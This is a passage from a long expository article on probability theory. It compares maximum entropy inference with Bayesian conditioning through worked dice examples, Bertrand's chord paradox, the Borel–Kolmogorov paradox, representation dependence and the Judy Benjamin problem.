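The physicist Arthur Hobson accepted the conclusion and denied that it was absurd. He held that a prediction with probability 1 is only the best possible on the given data, and may turn out wrong if the data were incomplete. Shimony replied that if a real die's centre of mass is displaced towards one face, the opposite face comes up more often. Certainty that the long-run average is 3.5 would therefore require giving probability zero to nearly all possible positions of the centre of mass. Someone who knows only that the object is a cube with numbered faces has no grounds for doing that, and a principle meant to express ignorance should not require it.

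A better defence is to deny that "the expected score is 4.5" is an event with a prior probability. On this view, it describes what the person's probabilities should now be, so the law of total probability has nothing to average over. This is consistent, but it gives up the idea that maximising entropy is a kind of conditioning. It is also hard to maintain when the constraint comes from a measurement, as it does for Jaynes's die, because a measurement result is an ordinary event whose probability can be assessed in advance.

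### Exchangeable tosses

Most Bayesians would analyse the die with an exchangeable model, one in which the probability of a sequence of tosses does not depend on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that a person whose probabilities for an infinite sequence of tosses are exchangeable behaves as if the die had a fixed but unknown loading, with a prior distribution over the possible loadings. Seidenfeld proved that no exchangeable prior reproduces Jaynes's answers if, as in the original problem, the average of the past tosses is used as the expected score of the next one.

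A record of a single toss shows why. If the toss is a 6, the average is 6, and the only distribution with an expected score of 6 makes another 6 certain. So the sequence "6, then 3" has probability zero. If the toss is a 3, the maximum entropy distribution with an expected score of 3 gives every face some probability, so "3, then 6" has a positive probability if a 3 was possible at all. Exchangeability requires the two sequences to be equally probable, so a 3 must be impossible. The argument extends to records of any fixed length by moving one toss at a time. It leaves only the models in which the die always lands on 1 or always lands on 6.

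*On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009) numerically compares the maximum entropy rule with three exchangeable models on such problems. When twelve tosses of a die average 6, all the methods correctly infer that each of those tosses was a 6. The maximum entropy rule also assigns probability 1 to a 6 on a new toss, which the paper finds unreasonable.

A person could be certain beforehand that each face is x times as probable as the next lower face, and uncertain only about x. As the record of tosses grows, conditioning then brings their probabilities for the next toss closer to Jaynes's answer for whatever average appears. But by the Friedman–Shimony theorem, they can't start with 1/6 for each face unless they are sure the die is fair. They would also need a reason to exclude every other kind of loading, such as a die that favours 1 and 6, and Jaynes's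 problem provides none.

The physicist van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, works out the more usual case, in which all possible loadings are equally likely beforehand. Each face again starts at 1/6. If a very long record averages 4.5, the probability of "3 or 4" on the next toss falls to 0.256. If the record averages 3.5, the six probabilities become

0.141, 0.166, 0.193, 0.193, 0.166, 0.141,

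and "3 or 4" rises to 0.386. This looks strange at first, since 3.5 is what a fair die would give. But the average rules out dice with heavy loadings towards either end, and those dice were part of the reason for giving 1 and 6 as much as 1/6. The rises and falls balance, as the law of total probability requires. Maximum entropy leaves every face at 1/6 in this case, so nothing compensates for the falls in the others.

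Van Enk also calculates the uncertainty that remains about each chance. For an average of 4.5, the chance of a 6 has a mean of 0.342 and a standard deviation of 0.196, which is far larger than the difference from Jaynes's 0.347. The choice of method hardly matters here for a bet on one toss, but it does for a bet on two 6s in a row. The Bayesian probability of two 6s is 0.342² + 0.196² ≈ 0.155, while squaring 0.347 gives 0.120. The Bayesian figure is higher because a first 6 is evidence that the die favours 6s. Jaynes admitted that his solution applies to a single toss and does not determine the probability of a pair.

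### Conditioning on long sequences

The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to reconcile the two methods in *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization* (1985). He replaced the six faces with long sequences of rolls, all equally probable, so that learning the expected score means conditioning on the sequences whose average matches it. By the conditional limit theorem, the resulting distribution for a single roll approaches the maximum entropy distribution as the sequences grow longer.

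The enlarged space satisfies the Friedman–Shimony theorem in the only way possible, because almost all of its sequences average about 3.5. For 10,000 rolls, only about five sequences in a billion average outside the range 3.4 to 3.6. Seidenfeld therefore called the agreement degenerate.

Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, defends Skyrms with a dilemma for the critics. Probability 1 in an infinite space does not mean that every alternative is impossible, so a person who starts with Skyrms's probabilities can still learn that the expected score is 5 and revise accordingly. On this reading, Yu argues, the theorem is harmless. If critics still object to a prior that restricts what evidence to expect, their objection applies to every enlargement of the space, because fixing any two of a person's probabilities for the faces, their updating rule and their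 expectations about future evidence restricts the third. Without any such enlargement, Bayesians could not learn from an expected value.

Yu is right that every enlarged space includes a prior over the evidence, and that Bayesians have no standard way to choose one. But some of these priors are much more reasonable than others. If all loadings of the die are equally likely, each face initially has probability 1/6, just as in Skyrms's space, and there is about a 12% chance that the expected score lies below 2.5 or above 4.5. A person with Skyrms's prior should be willing to offer odds of more than 10⁷⁹ to 1 against an average of exactly 4.5 in 1,000 rolls. Being able to revise later does not make it sensible to offer those odds on an unfamiliar die. Yu sees no qualitative difference between the two priors, but they lead to very different bets.

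Yu also praises maximum entropy for handling all kinds of evidence with one method, and points out that a Bayesian who wanted a uniform prior over the mean and another over the variance would need two unrelated formulas. This is a problem only for someone who insists that both priors be uniform. A Bayesian can start with one prior over the die's loadings and condition on a report about the mean, the variance or the number of 6s.

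Whether maximum entropy agrees with Bayesian conditioning depends on the prior. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) studies exchangeable models conditioned on the average of a long run of tosses. Conditioning shifts probability towards the loadings that make the average likely, and it also changes the distribution of individual tosses for each loading, as in the conditional limit theorem. If the average is 4.5 and the prior includes loadings with that mean, then in the limit those loadings receive all the probability and their toss distributions do not change. Jaynes's answer for the die comes from a prior that allows only a fair die, so conditioning can change only the distribution of the tosses.

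Even a tiny doubt about the die's fairness can change the answer. Suppose a person assigns probability 10⁻⁷⁰ to the die landing only on 4 and 5, equally often, and otherwise believes it is fair. Such a die is about 8 × 10⁷⁷ times as likely as a fair one to average exactly 4.5 over 1,000 tosses. Given that average, the 4-and-5 die is tens of millions of times as probable as the fair one, and the person should expect only 4s and 5s. So Skyrms's construction is a case of conditioning only for people who are certain the die is fair.

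### Williamson's case against conditioning

Williamson accepts that maximising entropy conflicts with Bayesian conditioning, and he therefore rejects conditioning. He examines each condition of the agreement theorem and argues that whenever one fails, maximising entropy afresh gives the better answer.

If the evidence was not among the events the person had considered, they must extend their probabilities to include it. Williamson points out that they can do this after the fact in any way they like. A doctor who believes to degree 1/2 that a patient has cancer could pick an irrelevant truth, such as that the moon is not made of blue cheese, declare that the probability of cancer given this truth had always been 0.99, and "condition" on it. This is a weakness because conditioning constrains a person only if they had the conditional probabilities before the evidence arrived, and nobody has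 probabilities ready for everything they might learn.

Evidence can also impose a constraint on a person's probabilities. In an example Williamson takes from Bacchus and colleagues, a person knows that Peterson is Scandinavian, believes to degree 0.2 that he is a Swede, and then learns that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes. The person had assigned probability 0.2 to this statistic, and 0.1 to the statistic being true and Peterson being a Swede. Conditioning therefore gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, though the evidence clearly supports 0.8. The example shows that the original probabilities were bad. Someone who had based their conditional probabilities on known frequencies would have reached 0.8 by conditioning. Williamson grants this, but adds that such a person is no longer much of a subjectivist. His objection therefore applies to subjective Bayesians who allow any coherent prior, not to conditioning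 itself.

Williamson argues that there are two possibilities for Seidenfeld's die after the person hears that the roll was odd. If the expected score of 3.5 is still a constraint, conditioning violates it and must be wrong. If it is no longer a constraint, maximising entropy gives each odd number a probability of one third, as conditioning does.

The loaded die shows what this choice leaves out. Suppose the expected score is 4.5 and the roll was odd. The three methods give:

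| Method | Probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|
| Keep the constraint and maximise entropy | 0.038, 0.174, 0.788 |
| Drop the constraint and maximise entropy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Condition the old distribution | 0.133, 0.280, 0.587 |

Keeping the constraint seems wrong, because the fact that a die averages 4.5 over all its rolls is no reason to expect the same average over its odd ones. Dropping it is no better, because learning that the roll was odd should not erase the knowledge that the die favoured high scores. Treating the information as a constraint on the die's physical chances doesn't help either. A die that averages 4.5 can divide the probability of an odd roll among 1, 3 and 5 in any way, so maximum entropy again gives each a probability of one third. Only conditioning keeps the tendency towards high scores and adjusts it to the new information.

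The extended rule, which minimises relative entropy from the current distribution, gives the last row of the table if the person imposes only the new event, as in Toda's derivation. A defender of maximum entropy can avoid Seidenfeld's clash by using the principle to choose the starting probabilities and relative entropy to update them. This approach does not remove the Friedman–Shimony problem, which concerns learning the expected value itself. The order of learning also matters. Someone who first learns that the roll was odd and then imposes an expected score of 4.5 ends up with the first row.

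Williamson prefers to start afresh because his rule doesn't bind people to their earlier probabilities. Critics had complained that maximum entropy makes learning impossible. With no constraints, the probability that the 101st raven is black is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 after conditioning on 100 black ravens. Williamson replies that observing 100 black ravens also imposes a new constraint, that the probability for the next raven should be close to 1. This gives the right result, but all the learning happens in the step from the sample to the constraint. Williamson leaves that step to statistical methods such as confidence intervals, whereas an exchangeable Bayesian model includes it.

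Williamson also questions the argument from sure losses, which Paul Teller published in 1973 and credited to David Lewis. Suppose everyone knows that the next piece of evidence will not count against some proposition, so a person's belief in it may rise but can't fall. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on the proposition from the person now and sell it back later at the same price or a higher one. Williamson concludes that anyone who changes their mind can suffer a sure loss in such a case, whatever rule they follow, so avoiding sure losses is a poor test of a rule. But the person's mistake is to sell at today's price when they know it may rise and can't fall. Someone who conditions, and whose probabilities include this knowledge, expects the later price to equal today's on average. Since the price can't fall, they are certain that it won't rise either. The sure loss arises when people's present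 beliefs ignore what they know about their future ones. Friedman found the same fault in someone who starts with a probability of 1/3 for the middle face and expects to learn the mean and update by maximising entropy.

### Events with probability zero

Conditioning has its own difficulty with events of probability zero, where its formula becomes 0/0. Such events are common with continuous quantities, since any exact value has probability zero. In Skyrms's space, an exact average over infinitely many rolls also has probability zero.

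*A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) begins with two independent standard normal variables that someone learns are equal. If we describe this event as "their difference is 0", the density of the common value x is proportional to exp(−x²), which is highest at 0. If we describe it as "their ratio is 1", the density is proportional to |x| exp(−x²), which is zero at 0. The densities differ because each description treats the event as the limit of a different set of nearby pairs. Pairs whose difference is almost 0 form a strip of constant width around the line of equal values, while pairs whose ratio is almost 1 form a wedge that widens away from the origin and so gives more weight to values far from 0. The paradox is named after Émile Borel and Andrey Kolmogorov, who discussed ambiguities of this kind.

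Trésor and Lukashchuk resolve the ambiguity by adding a metric, which defines the distance between any two possibilities. They minimise relative entropy from the prior, subject to a limit on the average squared distance from the event, and then let that limit shrink to zero. At each stage the solution is the prior multiplied by exp(−a d²), where d is the distance from the event (capped at a fixed value) and a grows as the limit shrinks. For an event with positive probability, the procedure gives ordinary conditioning.

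The answer still depends on the metric. Suppose an object is equally likely to be anywhere on the globe, and we learn which meridian circle it lies on. If we measure distance along the Earth's surface, the probability that the object is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/3. If we measure it in degrees on a flat map of latitude and longitude, the probability is 1/2. Trésor and Lukashchuk treat the metric as part of the model, and suggest choosing the one that fits the errors of the measuring instrument. In their simulations of a rotating object, with 2,000 trials at each noise level, 90% intervals had the right coverage when the metric matched the instrument, but not always when it didn't.

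In this solution the metric resolves the ambiguity, and a Bayesian can use a metric without maximising entropy. One can condition in the ordinary way on all the possibilities within a small distance of the event, and let the distance shrink. Klaus Mosegaard and Albert Tarantola had proposed this earlier, and it gives the same answer as the entropy method under the conditions of Trésor and Lukashchuk's existence theorem. Relative entropy mainly makes the computation easier, since the distribution at each stage is positive everywhere and standard sampling methods apply.

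## Dependence on how the outcomes are listed

Two descriptions of an event with probability zero can lead to different answers. Maximum entropy has a similar problem with as few as three ordinary outcomes. Grünwald imagines that Mr X can tell all three apart, while Mrs Y can see only whether the first one occurred. Neither knows anything else, so each maximises entropy by spreading the probability equally over their own list. Mr X gives the first outcome a probability of 1/3, and Mrs Y gives it 1/2.

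This is the oldest objection to the principle of insufficient reason, and maximum entropy inherits it because the two principles are the same when there are no constraints. Some defenders reply that Mr X and Mrs Y face different experiments and may reasonably disagree, but one person can run into the same conflict. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, ask how probable it is that an object is colourful if we know nothing about it. If "colourful" is the only property in the list, the answer is 1/2. If the list has red, blue and green as separate properties, any of which makes an object colourful, seven of the eight combinations are colourful and the answer is 7/8. If no object can have two colours, four cases remain and the answer is 3/4.

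### Lists with constraints

The result can still depend on how the outcomes are listed when there are constraints. Suppose we learn that half of all birds fly. If the basic properties are "bird" and "flies", there are four combinations. Giving each a probability of 1/4 meets the constraint, so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. If the properties are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three combinations, because every flying bird is a bird. Each gets 1/3, so the probability of a bird is 2/3.

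Seidenfeld constructed a case with a die whose expected score is 55/14, or about 3.93. Someone who lists the six faces tilts the probabilities towards high scores, because 55/14 is more than 3.5, the average for equally likely faces. Another person distinguishes fourteen visible arrangements of the die, of which one shows a 1, two show a 2, three a 3, two a 4, three a 5 and three a 6. The arrangements' average score is 55/14, so this person learns nothing from the constraint and gives each arrangement probability 1/14. The table also covers an expected score of 4.5.

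| Expected score | List | Probabilities of faces 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 55/14 | Six faces | 0.111, 0.129, 0.150, 0.174, 0.202, 0.234 |
| 55/14 | Fourteen arrangements | 0.071, 0.143, 0.214, 0.143, 0.214, 0.214 |
| 4.5 | Six faces | 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 |
| 4.5 | Fourteen arrangements | 0.032, 0.083, 0.159, 0.135, 0.259, 0.331 |

With fourteen arrangements, a 3 is more probable than a 4 even when the die favours high scores. In 1968 Jaynes thought that maximum entropy might be "the final solution to the problem of assigning discrete priors", and that only continuous quantities needed further work. Seidenfeld's example shows that a finite list of outcomes can be just as ambiguous as a continuous quantity.

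### Lengths and volumes

Suppose we know only that the side of a cube is between 1 and 2 centimetres. If we spread the probability evenly over the possible lengths, the side is shorter than 1.5 centimetres with probability 1/2. But the volume is then between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres, and we could just as well spread the probability evenly over that range. A side of 1.5 gives a volume of 3.375, so the same event has probability (3.375 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.339. A uniform distribution over length is not uniform over volume, because equal steps in length produce larger and larger steps in volume.

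Each of these distributions has the greatest entropy on its own scale, if we replace the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral. Jaynes pointed out that nobody had derived this integral formula from anything, since Shannon's theorem covers only discrete outcomes. He started from a discrete list instead and let the points become denser, which leads to

−∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx,

where m(x) is proportional to the density of the points. Points that are evenly spaced in length give one m, and points evenly spaced in volume give another. Apart from its sign, the formula is the relative entropy of p from m, so for a given m the answer no longer changes with the variable. But if we know only the range of x, the maximum entropy distribution is m itself, rescaled to sum to 1. The reference measure therefore has to describe "complete ignorance" before maximum entropy can start.

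### Symmetry between problems

Jaynes proposed finding the reference measure by looking for changes that leave the problem the same. He distinguished indifference between events, on which intuition is unreliable, from indifference between problems. Two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, so a change of units that produces an equivalent problem must not alter the distribution.

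His example is a process with an unknown rate λ, such as the number of events per second. Two observers have watches that run at different speeds, so one measures a rate λ and the other measures qλ. If both know nothing about the time scale, they should use the same function f, and consistency between their descriptions requires

f(λ) = q f(qλ)

for every q. The solution is f(λ) proportional to 1/λ, a rule that Harold Jeffreys had already suggested for positive quantities.

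The same argument applies to the cube if we have no information about the unit of length. The reference measure is then proportional to 1/x for the side x and to 1/v for the volume v. The probability that the side is below 1.5 is log 1.5/log 2 ≈ 0.585, and calculating by volume gives the same number, log 3.375/log 8. This avoids an arbitrary choice between length and volume, but only because volume is a power of length and we treat the unit as unknown.

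The weighting 1/x also has an infinite total over all positive numbers, so it is not a probability distribution unless the range is limited. Jaynes regarded complete ignorance as an idealisation, noting that moving a problem from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula would change it. He expected practical information to limit the range.

The symmetry can be hard to identify. Suppose a chemist finds a jar of an unknown compound, and one sample dissolves in water. If the chemist started with a uniform distribution over the proportion of samples that dissolve, the next one dissolves with probability 2/3. Most chemists would be much more confident that it will dissolve. To find another starting distribution, Jaynes imagined a population of people with conflicting beliefs about the probability θ that a sample dissolves. He required the distribution of their beliefs to stay the same when they all receive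 the same new evidence. The density must then be proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which gives most of the weight to values near 0 and 1. After one sample dissolves, nearly all the weight is on the proposition that every sample will.

Jaynes accepted that the uniform distribution is right for someone who already knows that both results are possible. Two chemists who both say they know nothing may therefore need different reference measures, depending on details that neither has mentioned.

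### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example of the ambiguity in 1889. He asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. A chord is longer than the side if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. There are at least three natural ways to choose the chord:

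- Choose its distance from the centre uniformly, between zero and one radius. The answer is 1/2.
- Fix one end and choose the direction uniformly. The long chords occupy 60 of the 180 degrees, so the answer is 1/3.
- Choose its midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle. The inner circle, with half the radius, has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Most writers concluded that the question was incomplete. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. He argued that the question has one answer, because the answer can't depend on anything the question leaves out, including the size and position of the circle.

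The answer cannot be 1/3 if it must be the same for circles of every size. Any straw that crosses a concentric circle of half the radius also crosses the larger one. If the second method describes the straws on the larger circle, the probability of a long chord on the smaller circle is 0.483 instead of 1/3. The answer is the same at every size only if the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre is (r/R)^q, where R is the radius and q is a positive constant. The first method has q = 1 and the third has q = 2.

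The requirement that the density be the same wherever the circle is placed then determines q. If we move the circle a distance b, a straw whose midpoint was at a distance r in the direction θ has its midpoint at a distance |r − b cos θ| from the new centre. The density in terms of r and θ is proportional to r^(q−1), so r^(q−1) must equal |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) for every b. This holds only if q = 1, which gives the answer 1/2.

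Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths in 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the prediction. Jaynes attributed this to the tossers' lack of skill. Any other distribution of chord lengths would have to change when the circle moved slightly, and a person who can barely hit the circle can't control the straws that finely.

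The experiment is good evidence about straws but does not settle Bertrand's question about chords. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same three symmetries (rotation, size and position) can produce any of Bertrand's answers, depending on how the chord is selected. For instance, if a thrown dart marks the chord's midpoint, moving the circle should not change how the darts scatter, so they are uniform over the area and the answer is 1/4. Drory also described an experiment that supports a symmetry argument with a different answer from Jaynes's. His conclusion that one still has to define the selection procedure seems right. Jaynes's argument is useful once we know that someone is tossing straws, but Bertrand did not specify this.

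Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, divides responses to the paradox into those that split the question into several and those, like Jaynes's, that treat it as one question with an answer. He argues that Jaynes's symmetry requirement doesn't resolve the paradox. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, conclude that maximum entropy does no better on the chord problem than the principle of indifference, and that it introduces a new paradox. The first conclusion is unsurprising, because maximising entropy without constraints returns the reference measure.

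Other authors still hope for a unique answer. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) arrives at 1/2 after specifying the kind of object chosen at random, but its method also gives averages equal to Bertrand's other two values. Chechile, in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, first settles which variable to use when maximising entropy. Both proposals add something the original question leaves out.

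Jaynes admitted that he could not solve a problem from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If we spread the probability evenly over the proportion of wine, the answer is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, which is at most 1, the answer is 1/3. Weighting the ratio x by 1/x doesn't help, because x can be arbitrarily close to zero and almost all the weight would go to nearly pure wine. Jaynes suggested that the question leaves so much open that no distribution can have all the required symmetries. Parker and Jeynes, in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, add Benford's law, an observed pattern in the leading digits of many kinds of data. This may give a definite answer, but to a problem that includes more information than the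 original.

### Moving the question to the prior

Different lists can give the same answer if we already have a reference measure. If Mrs Y gives "not the first" twice the weight of "the first", she agrees with Mr X on 1/3. In Seidenfeld's example, each face can keep a total weight of 1/6, divided equally among its arrangements. An arrangement that shows a 2 then has a weight of 1/12, and one that shows a 3 has 1/18. Minimising entropy relative to these weights gives the same probabilities for the faces as maximising entropy over the list of six faces.

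Grünwald proved that this works whenever the new list can still express the constraint and its weights correspond to the old ones. This property is close to the invariance that Shore and Johnson took as an axiom. He explains it with the lottery behind the logarithmic loss. If a ticket on any one of three outcomes costs 1 and pays 3, a ticket on "the second or the third" should pay 1.5. Mrs Y weights her two cases equally, so she is playing a different game in which each ticket pays 2.

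This removes the inconsistency but leaves open where the weights come from. Grünwald thinks that a die's symmetry makes its six faces the natural list, and that dependence on the list is a problem only where no natural list exists. This is a good answer for dice, but it relies on knowledge about cubes and would not be justified for six unfamiliar outcomes with the same average.

### The price of independence from the list

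Halpern and Koller asked whether any rule could avoid the problem. They call a rule representation independent if it gives the same answers under every change of description that adds no information about the original possibilities. They proved that when such a rule is given only facts that are certain, it can give no narrower range than 0 to 1 for the probability of any event those facts neither establish nor exclude.

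Suppose that, with no information, a rule gives "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. "Red or not red" has the same form as "colourful or not colourful", so red must also have probability α, and so must blue and green. If every colourful object is exactly one of red, blue or green, the probability of "colourful" is 3α, which equals α only if α is zero.

Halpern and Koller also proved that a representation-independent rule cannot treat unrelated matters as independent by default. This affects the axiomatic arguments because the strong form of system independence requires that default. Someone who rejects maximum entropy only because its answers depend on how the outcomes are listed must therefore reject any replacement that keeps the default. The equally weighted average of all candidate distributions is no better. Paris showed that adding an irrelevant distinction to the list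 can change this average, though it does not affect the maximum entropy answer. For a three-sided die with an expected score of 2.5, the average probability of rolling a 1 is 0.125. If we add an unrelated coin toss and average over distributions on the six combinations, it becomes 0.130.

These results make representation dependence less troubling, but they don't show that any particular list of outcomes is right. One can also take them as a reason to accept weak conclusions, such as that the probability of a six lies between 0 and 0.7.

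One reply is that a choice of language carries information about the world, which Halpern and Koller find plausible up to a point. But suppose one machine has sensors for temperature and motion, another has sensors for colour and distance, and neither has observed anything yet. If each uses the language of its sensors, they may assign different probabilities to the distance of a tree, and would have to change them if they swapped sensors. This seems unreasonable, since neither has learned anything about the tree.

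They recommend a compromise in which the reasoner decides which changes of description are reasonable and requires the same answers only under those changes. For example, replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" may count as reasonable, but replacing "red" with "sparrow" does not. The reasoner then takes a set of priors that is closed under the reasonable changes and minimises relative entropy from each prior. If the priors correspond under a change of description, so do all later conclusions.

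The same theorem shows that ordinary maximum entropy is unaffected by a new description when that description splits every outcome into the same number of parts. Recording which hand threw the die splits each face into two outcomes, so the answer stays the same. The fourteen arrangements split a 3 into three parts and leave a 1 whole, so the answer changes. The compromise is sensible, but a reasoner who allows many changes of description needs many priors and so reaches vaguer conclusions.

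### Safe and unsafe predictions

Grünwald looked for a solution in how people use the maximum entropy distribution. He sees it as a strategy for the game with logarithmic loss, so he doesn't expect it to be a good basis for every prediction. He compares it with naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that assume an item's features are independent within each class. They often classify items well but could fail badly at predicting one feature from another.

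His criterion compares the quantity we want to predict with the quantity whose average we know. Some predictions are completely safe. For example, a game might pay 2 for every point on the die, minus a fee of 3. If the expected score is 4.5, the expected payment is 6 for every distribution that meets this constraint. This holds for any list of outcomes, because the payment is a constant plus a multiple of the score. The expected logarithmic loss of the maximum entropy forecast is safe in the same sense, because the forecast is an equalizer rule.

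The probability of a six is not safe in this way, since without a reference measure it can be any number strictly between 0 and 0.7, depending on the weights. For such cases, Grünwald proposes giving equal weight to each possible value of the averaged quantity, rather than to each item on a list. The score of a die has six possible values, so the list of six faces and the list of fourteen arrangements both lead to a probability of 0.347 for a six. The probability of any event determined by the score then doesn't depend on the list. Grünwald calls these predictions well defined and considers them reasonable guesses that may be wrong.

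Questions whose answers the averaged quantity does not determine remain ill defined. Suppose we know only that the die lands on an even number with probability 0.6. This distinguishes even from odd, but not a 6 from a 2 or a 4. Maximum entropy gives a 6 a probability of 0.2 if we list the six faces, and 0.257 if we list the fourteen arrangements. If there is no reason to prefer one of the lists, Grünwald advises against using maximum entropy for this question. The same advice applies to Mr X and Mrs Y, who have no constraint that distinguishes any of the outcomes.

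However, giving the possible scores equal weights is still a choice. For the seven-sided die with two 6s, equal weights on the scores give a six a probability of 0.347, whereas equal weights on the sides give 0.420. People who have heard the same average will agree if they follow Grünwald's proposal, but their answer may be poor if some scores can occur in more ways than others. His criterion is more convincing as a warning about which questions not to answer.

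## The Judy Benjamin problem

The choice of list matters less when a reasoner starts from a distribution that everybody accepts, but minimising relative entropy from that distribution can still lead to a conclusion most people reject. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published the best-known case in 1981. In it, a soldier hears something that seems to have no bearing on whether she is in friendly territory, yet the rule makes her more confident that she is.

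### Van Fraassen's story

Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, took his heroine from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her Blue Army patrol get lost in a swamp during war games. The area has a Blue half and a Red half, each with a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. Nobody in the patrol understands the map, so Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She radios her own headquarters and describes what she remembers of the patrol's movements. Before the radio goes dead, the duty officer tells her that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area.

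Van Fraassen later put the question to many seminar and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly answered that Blue should keep its probability of 1/2, according to Grove and Halpern's *Probability Update* (2013, dating from 1997). On this view the message only moves probability within Red, to 3/8 for the Headquarters area and 1/8 for the Second Company area.

Minimising relative entropy gives 0.351 and 0.117 for these two areas, and 0.533 for Blue. Van Fraassen had defended the rule a year earlier, partly because it agrees with conditioning when the information is that an event occurred. It also agrees with a rule that Richard Jeffrey had devised for uncertain observations, such as a glimpse of a coloured cloth by candlelight. Jeffrey's rule assigns new probabilities to the possible colours and leaves all probabilities given each colour unchanged. Judy's message fits neither case. Van Fraassen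 wrote that the danger of the enemy's headquarters seemed to be "causing Judy Benjamin to indulge in wishful thinking".

### Why Blue gains

Let b be Judy's new probability for Blue and q the probability of the Headquarters area given Red. The relative entropy from her old distribution has a part for the choice between Blue and Red and a part for the split within Red:

b log 2b + (1 − b) log 2(1 − b) + (1 − b) r.

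Here r = log 2 − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. This is the relative entropy of the new split within Red from the old even one. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b/(1 − b) = exp(r).

For q = 3/4, r is 0.131 and b is 0.533.

In the last term, the change within Red adds r times the probability that Judy gives to Red, so she can reduce the total by moving some probability to Blue. The first two terms are flat at b = 1/2, so a small move barely increases them. Blue's probability therefore rises whenever r is positive, which is the case for every split except the even one. Odds of 1 to 3 raise it exactly as much as odds of 3 to 1. With odds of 7 to 1, it rises to 0.578, and as the odds grow without limit, r approaches log 2 and b approaches 2/3.

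The same happens with dice. By this rule, someone who thinks a die is fair and learns that its low scores (1, 2 and 3) average 2.2 should lower the probability of a low score from 0.5 to 0.492. The probability falls by the same amount if the low scores average 1.8.

Grove and Halpern ask what Judy should think if she knows that such a message is coming but not which odds it will give. Unless the odds are even, she will become more confident of Blue, so it seems she should be more confident already. The Friedman–Shimony theorem raises the same problem. McCutcheon (2020), in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, calls this a violation of reflection, the principle that a person's present probabilities should equal the average of those they expect to have later.

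### Other distance rules

In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers, Continued*, Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986) set out principles that an updating rule should satisfy. They found that rival rules, which measure the distance from the old distribution differently, also raise the probability of Blue. The table shows how much each of three rules raises it, where p₀ is the old distribution and p the new one.

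| Quantity to minimise | Blue at 3 to 1 | Blue at 7 to 1 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, Σ p log(p/p₀) | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.667 |
| Hellinger distance, Σ (√p − √p₀)² | 0.517 | 0.546 | 0.667 |
| Sum of squares, Σ p²/p₀ | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.667 |

This answers the charge that relative entropy is uniquely odd but creates another difficulty. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), Douven and Romeijn point out that the rules in the earlier literature each give Red a different probability, and that nobody has given principled grounds for choosing among them.

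### The limiting case

All three rules reach 2/3 for the same reason. Peter Williams, another defender of relative entropy, wrote to van Fraassen about the case in which the officer is certain that Judy, if in Red, is in the Headquarters area. Judy can then rule out the Red Second Company area, which leaves three equally probable quadrants. Two of them are Blue, so conditioning gives Blue a probability of 2/3.

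Van Fraassen added this point to his article while it was in press and thought it might begin to justify the rule. If the probability of Blue must rise to 2/3 when q = 1, and a tiny change in q should not make Judy's beliefs jump, then the probability of Blue must also rise when q is close to 1. Van Fraassen and his colleagues later made agreement with conditioning in these extreme cases their first principle, and he took it as a refutation of the popular answer.

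This is a strong argument if the message amounts to "you are not in the Red Second Company area". It supports a rise near the limit, but does not by itself require one at odds of 3 to 1.

Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, compares the limiting case with another puzzle. Sleeping Beauty knows that researchers will wake her only on Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. They erase her memory of Monday's waking, so when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. Philosophers disagree about whether her probability for heads should then be 1/2 or 1/3. Being awake rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, so if all four combinations of coin and day start out equally probable, the probability of heads falls to 1/3. Heads corresponds to Red, and Tuesday to the Second Company area. Those who answer 1/2 deny that waking gives Beauty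 any evidence about the coin, since she was certain to wake. What she can learn from being awake depends on how the researchers planned the wakings, and Judy likewise needs to know how the officer came to send his message.

### The evidence behind the message

Suppose Judy mentioned that the patrol had passed a water tower. The officer knows that 60% of patrols in the Red Headquarters area pass one, and 20% of those in the Red Second Company area. This is enough for his message, because it makes the odds within Red exactly 3 to 1. But the probability of Blue depends on a third number, the proportion s of Blue patrols that pass a water tower. By conditioning, it is

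s/(s + 0.4).

| Blue patrols that pass a water tower | Probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.333 |
| 40% | 0.500 |
| 45.6% | 0.533 |
| 60% | 0.600 |

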